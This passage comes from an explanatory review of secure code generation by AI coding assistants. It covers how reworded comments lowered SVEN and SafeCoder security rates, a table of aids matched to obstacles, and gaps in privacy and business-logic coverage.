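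Rewording the comments in the code also weakened the protection. When the comments read like a novice's question, the share of SVEN's code that CodeQL rated secure fell 9 points from 93.7%. SafeCoder's share fell from 89.0% to 86.3%.

### Matching the aids to the obstacles

Most of these aids address the unstated requirement, and fewer address missing knowledge of the system or weak checking.

| Aid | Obstacle it addresses | What it leaves open |
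|---|---|---|
| Safe defaults | Unstated requirements | Rules specific to one application |
| Retrieved security knowledge | Unstated requirements | Rules specific to one application |
| Security training | Unstated requirements | Whether the model still programs as well |
| Written security rules | Unstated or vague requirements | Anything the team didn't think to write down |
| The project's own security code, added to the request | Missing context | Facts outside the repository |
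| Tests the assistant writes | Weak checking | Wrong or incomplete tests |
| Static analysis feedback | Weak checking | Flaws without a rule, and warnings that contradict the task |

If the missing context is in the repository, tracing data flows can find some of the relevant checks. But Yu and colleagues found that models given the right check often didn't use it or used it incorrectly. Among programs that worked but were vulnerable, these two mistakes were about twice as common with context chosen for security as with context chosen for functionality (21 versus 11 per 100 attempts).

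None of these experiments tested a remedy for failures caused by facts missing from the repository. For example, an assistant can't determine from the CWE catalogue whether a shop's support staff may read customers' orders. A written specification could include that rule, but Marri tested general security rules and acknowledges that they don't address flaws in an application's business logic.

The experiments on these aids didn't measure compliance with privacy requirements either. The data minimisation guidelines for Android apps come closest to a tested aid, but they were scored on the same ten scenarios they were derived from. Marri's constitution includes a rule that logs must not contain passwords, and it caught a draft that wrote each new customer's password to an audit log. The corrected version still logs the customer's email address and phone number. This satisfies the security rule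 but, as with the message log, doesn't establish whether the code meets privacy requirements.

Safe defaults could also help protect privacy. A database library could refuse to create a table of personal data unless the program states a retention period, much as the Python token library requires an algorithm. This would make it harder for developers to keep data indefinitely by accident. But an assistant might fill in "90 days" only because the library requires a number, whereas it can usually find the right algorithm in the code or the request.
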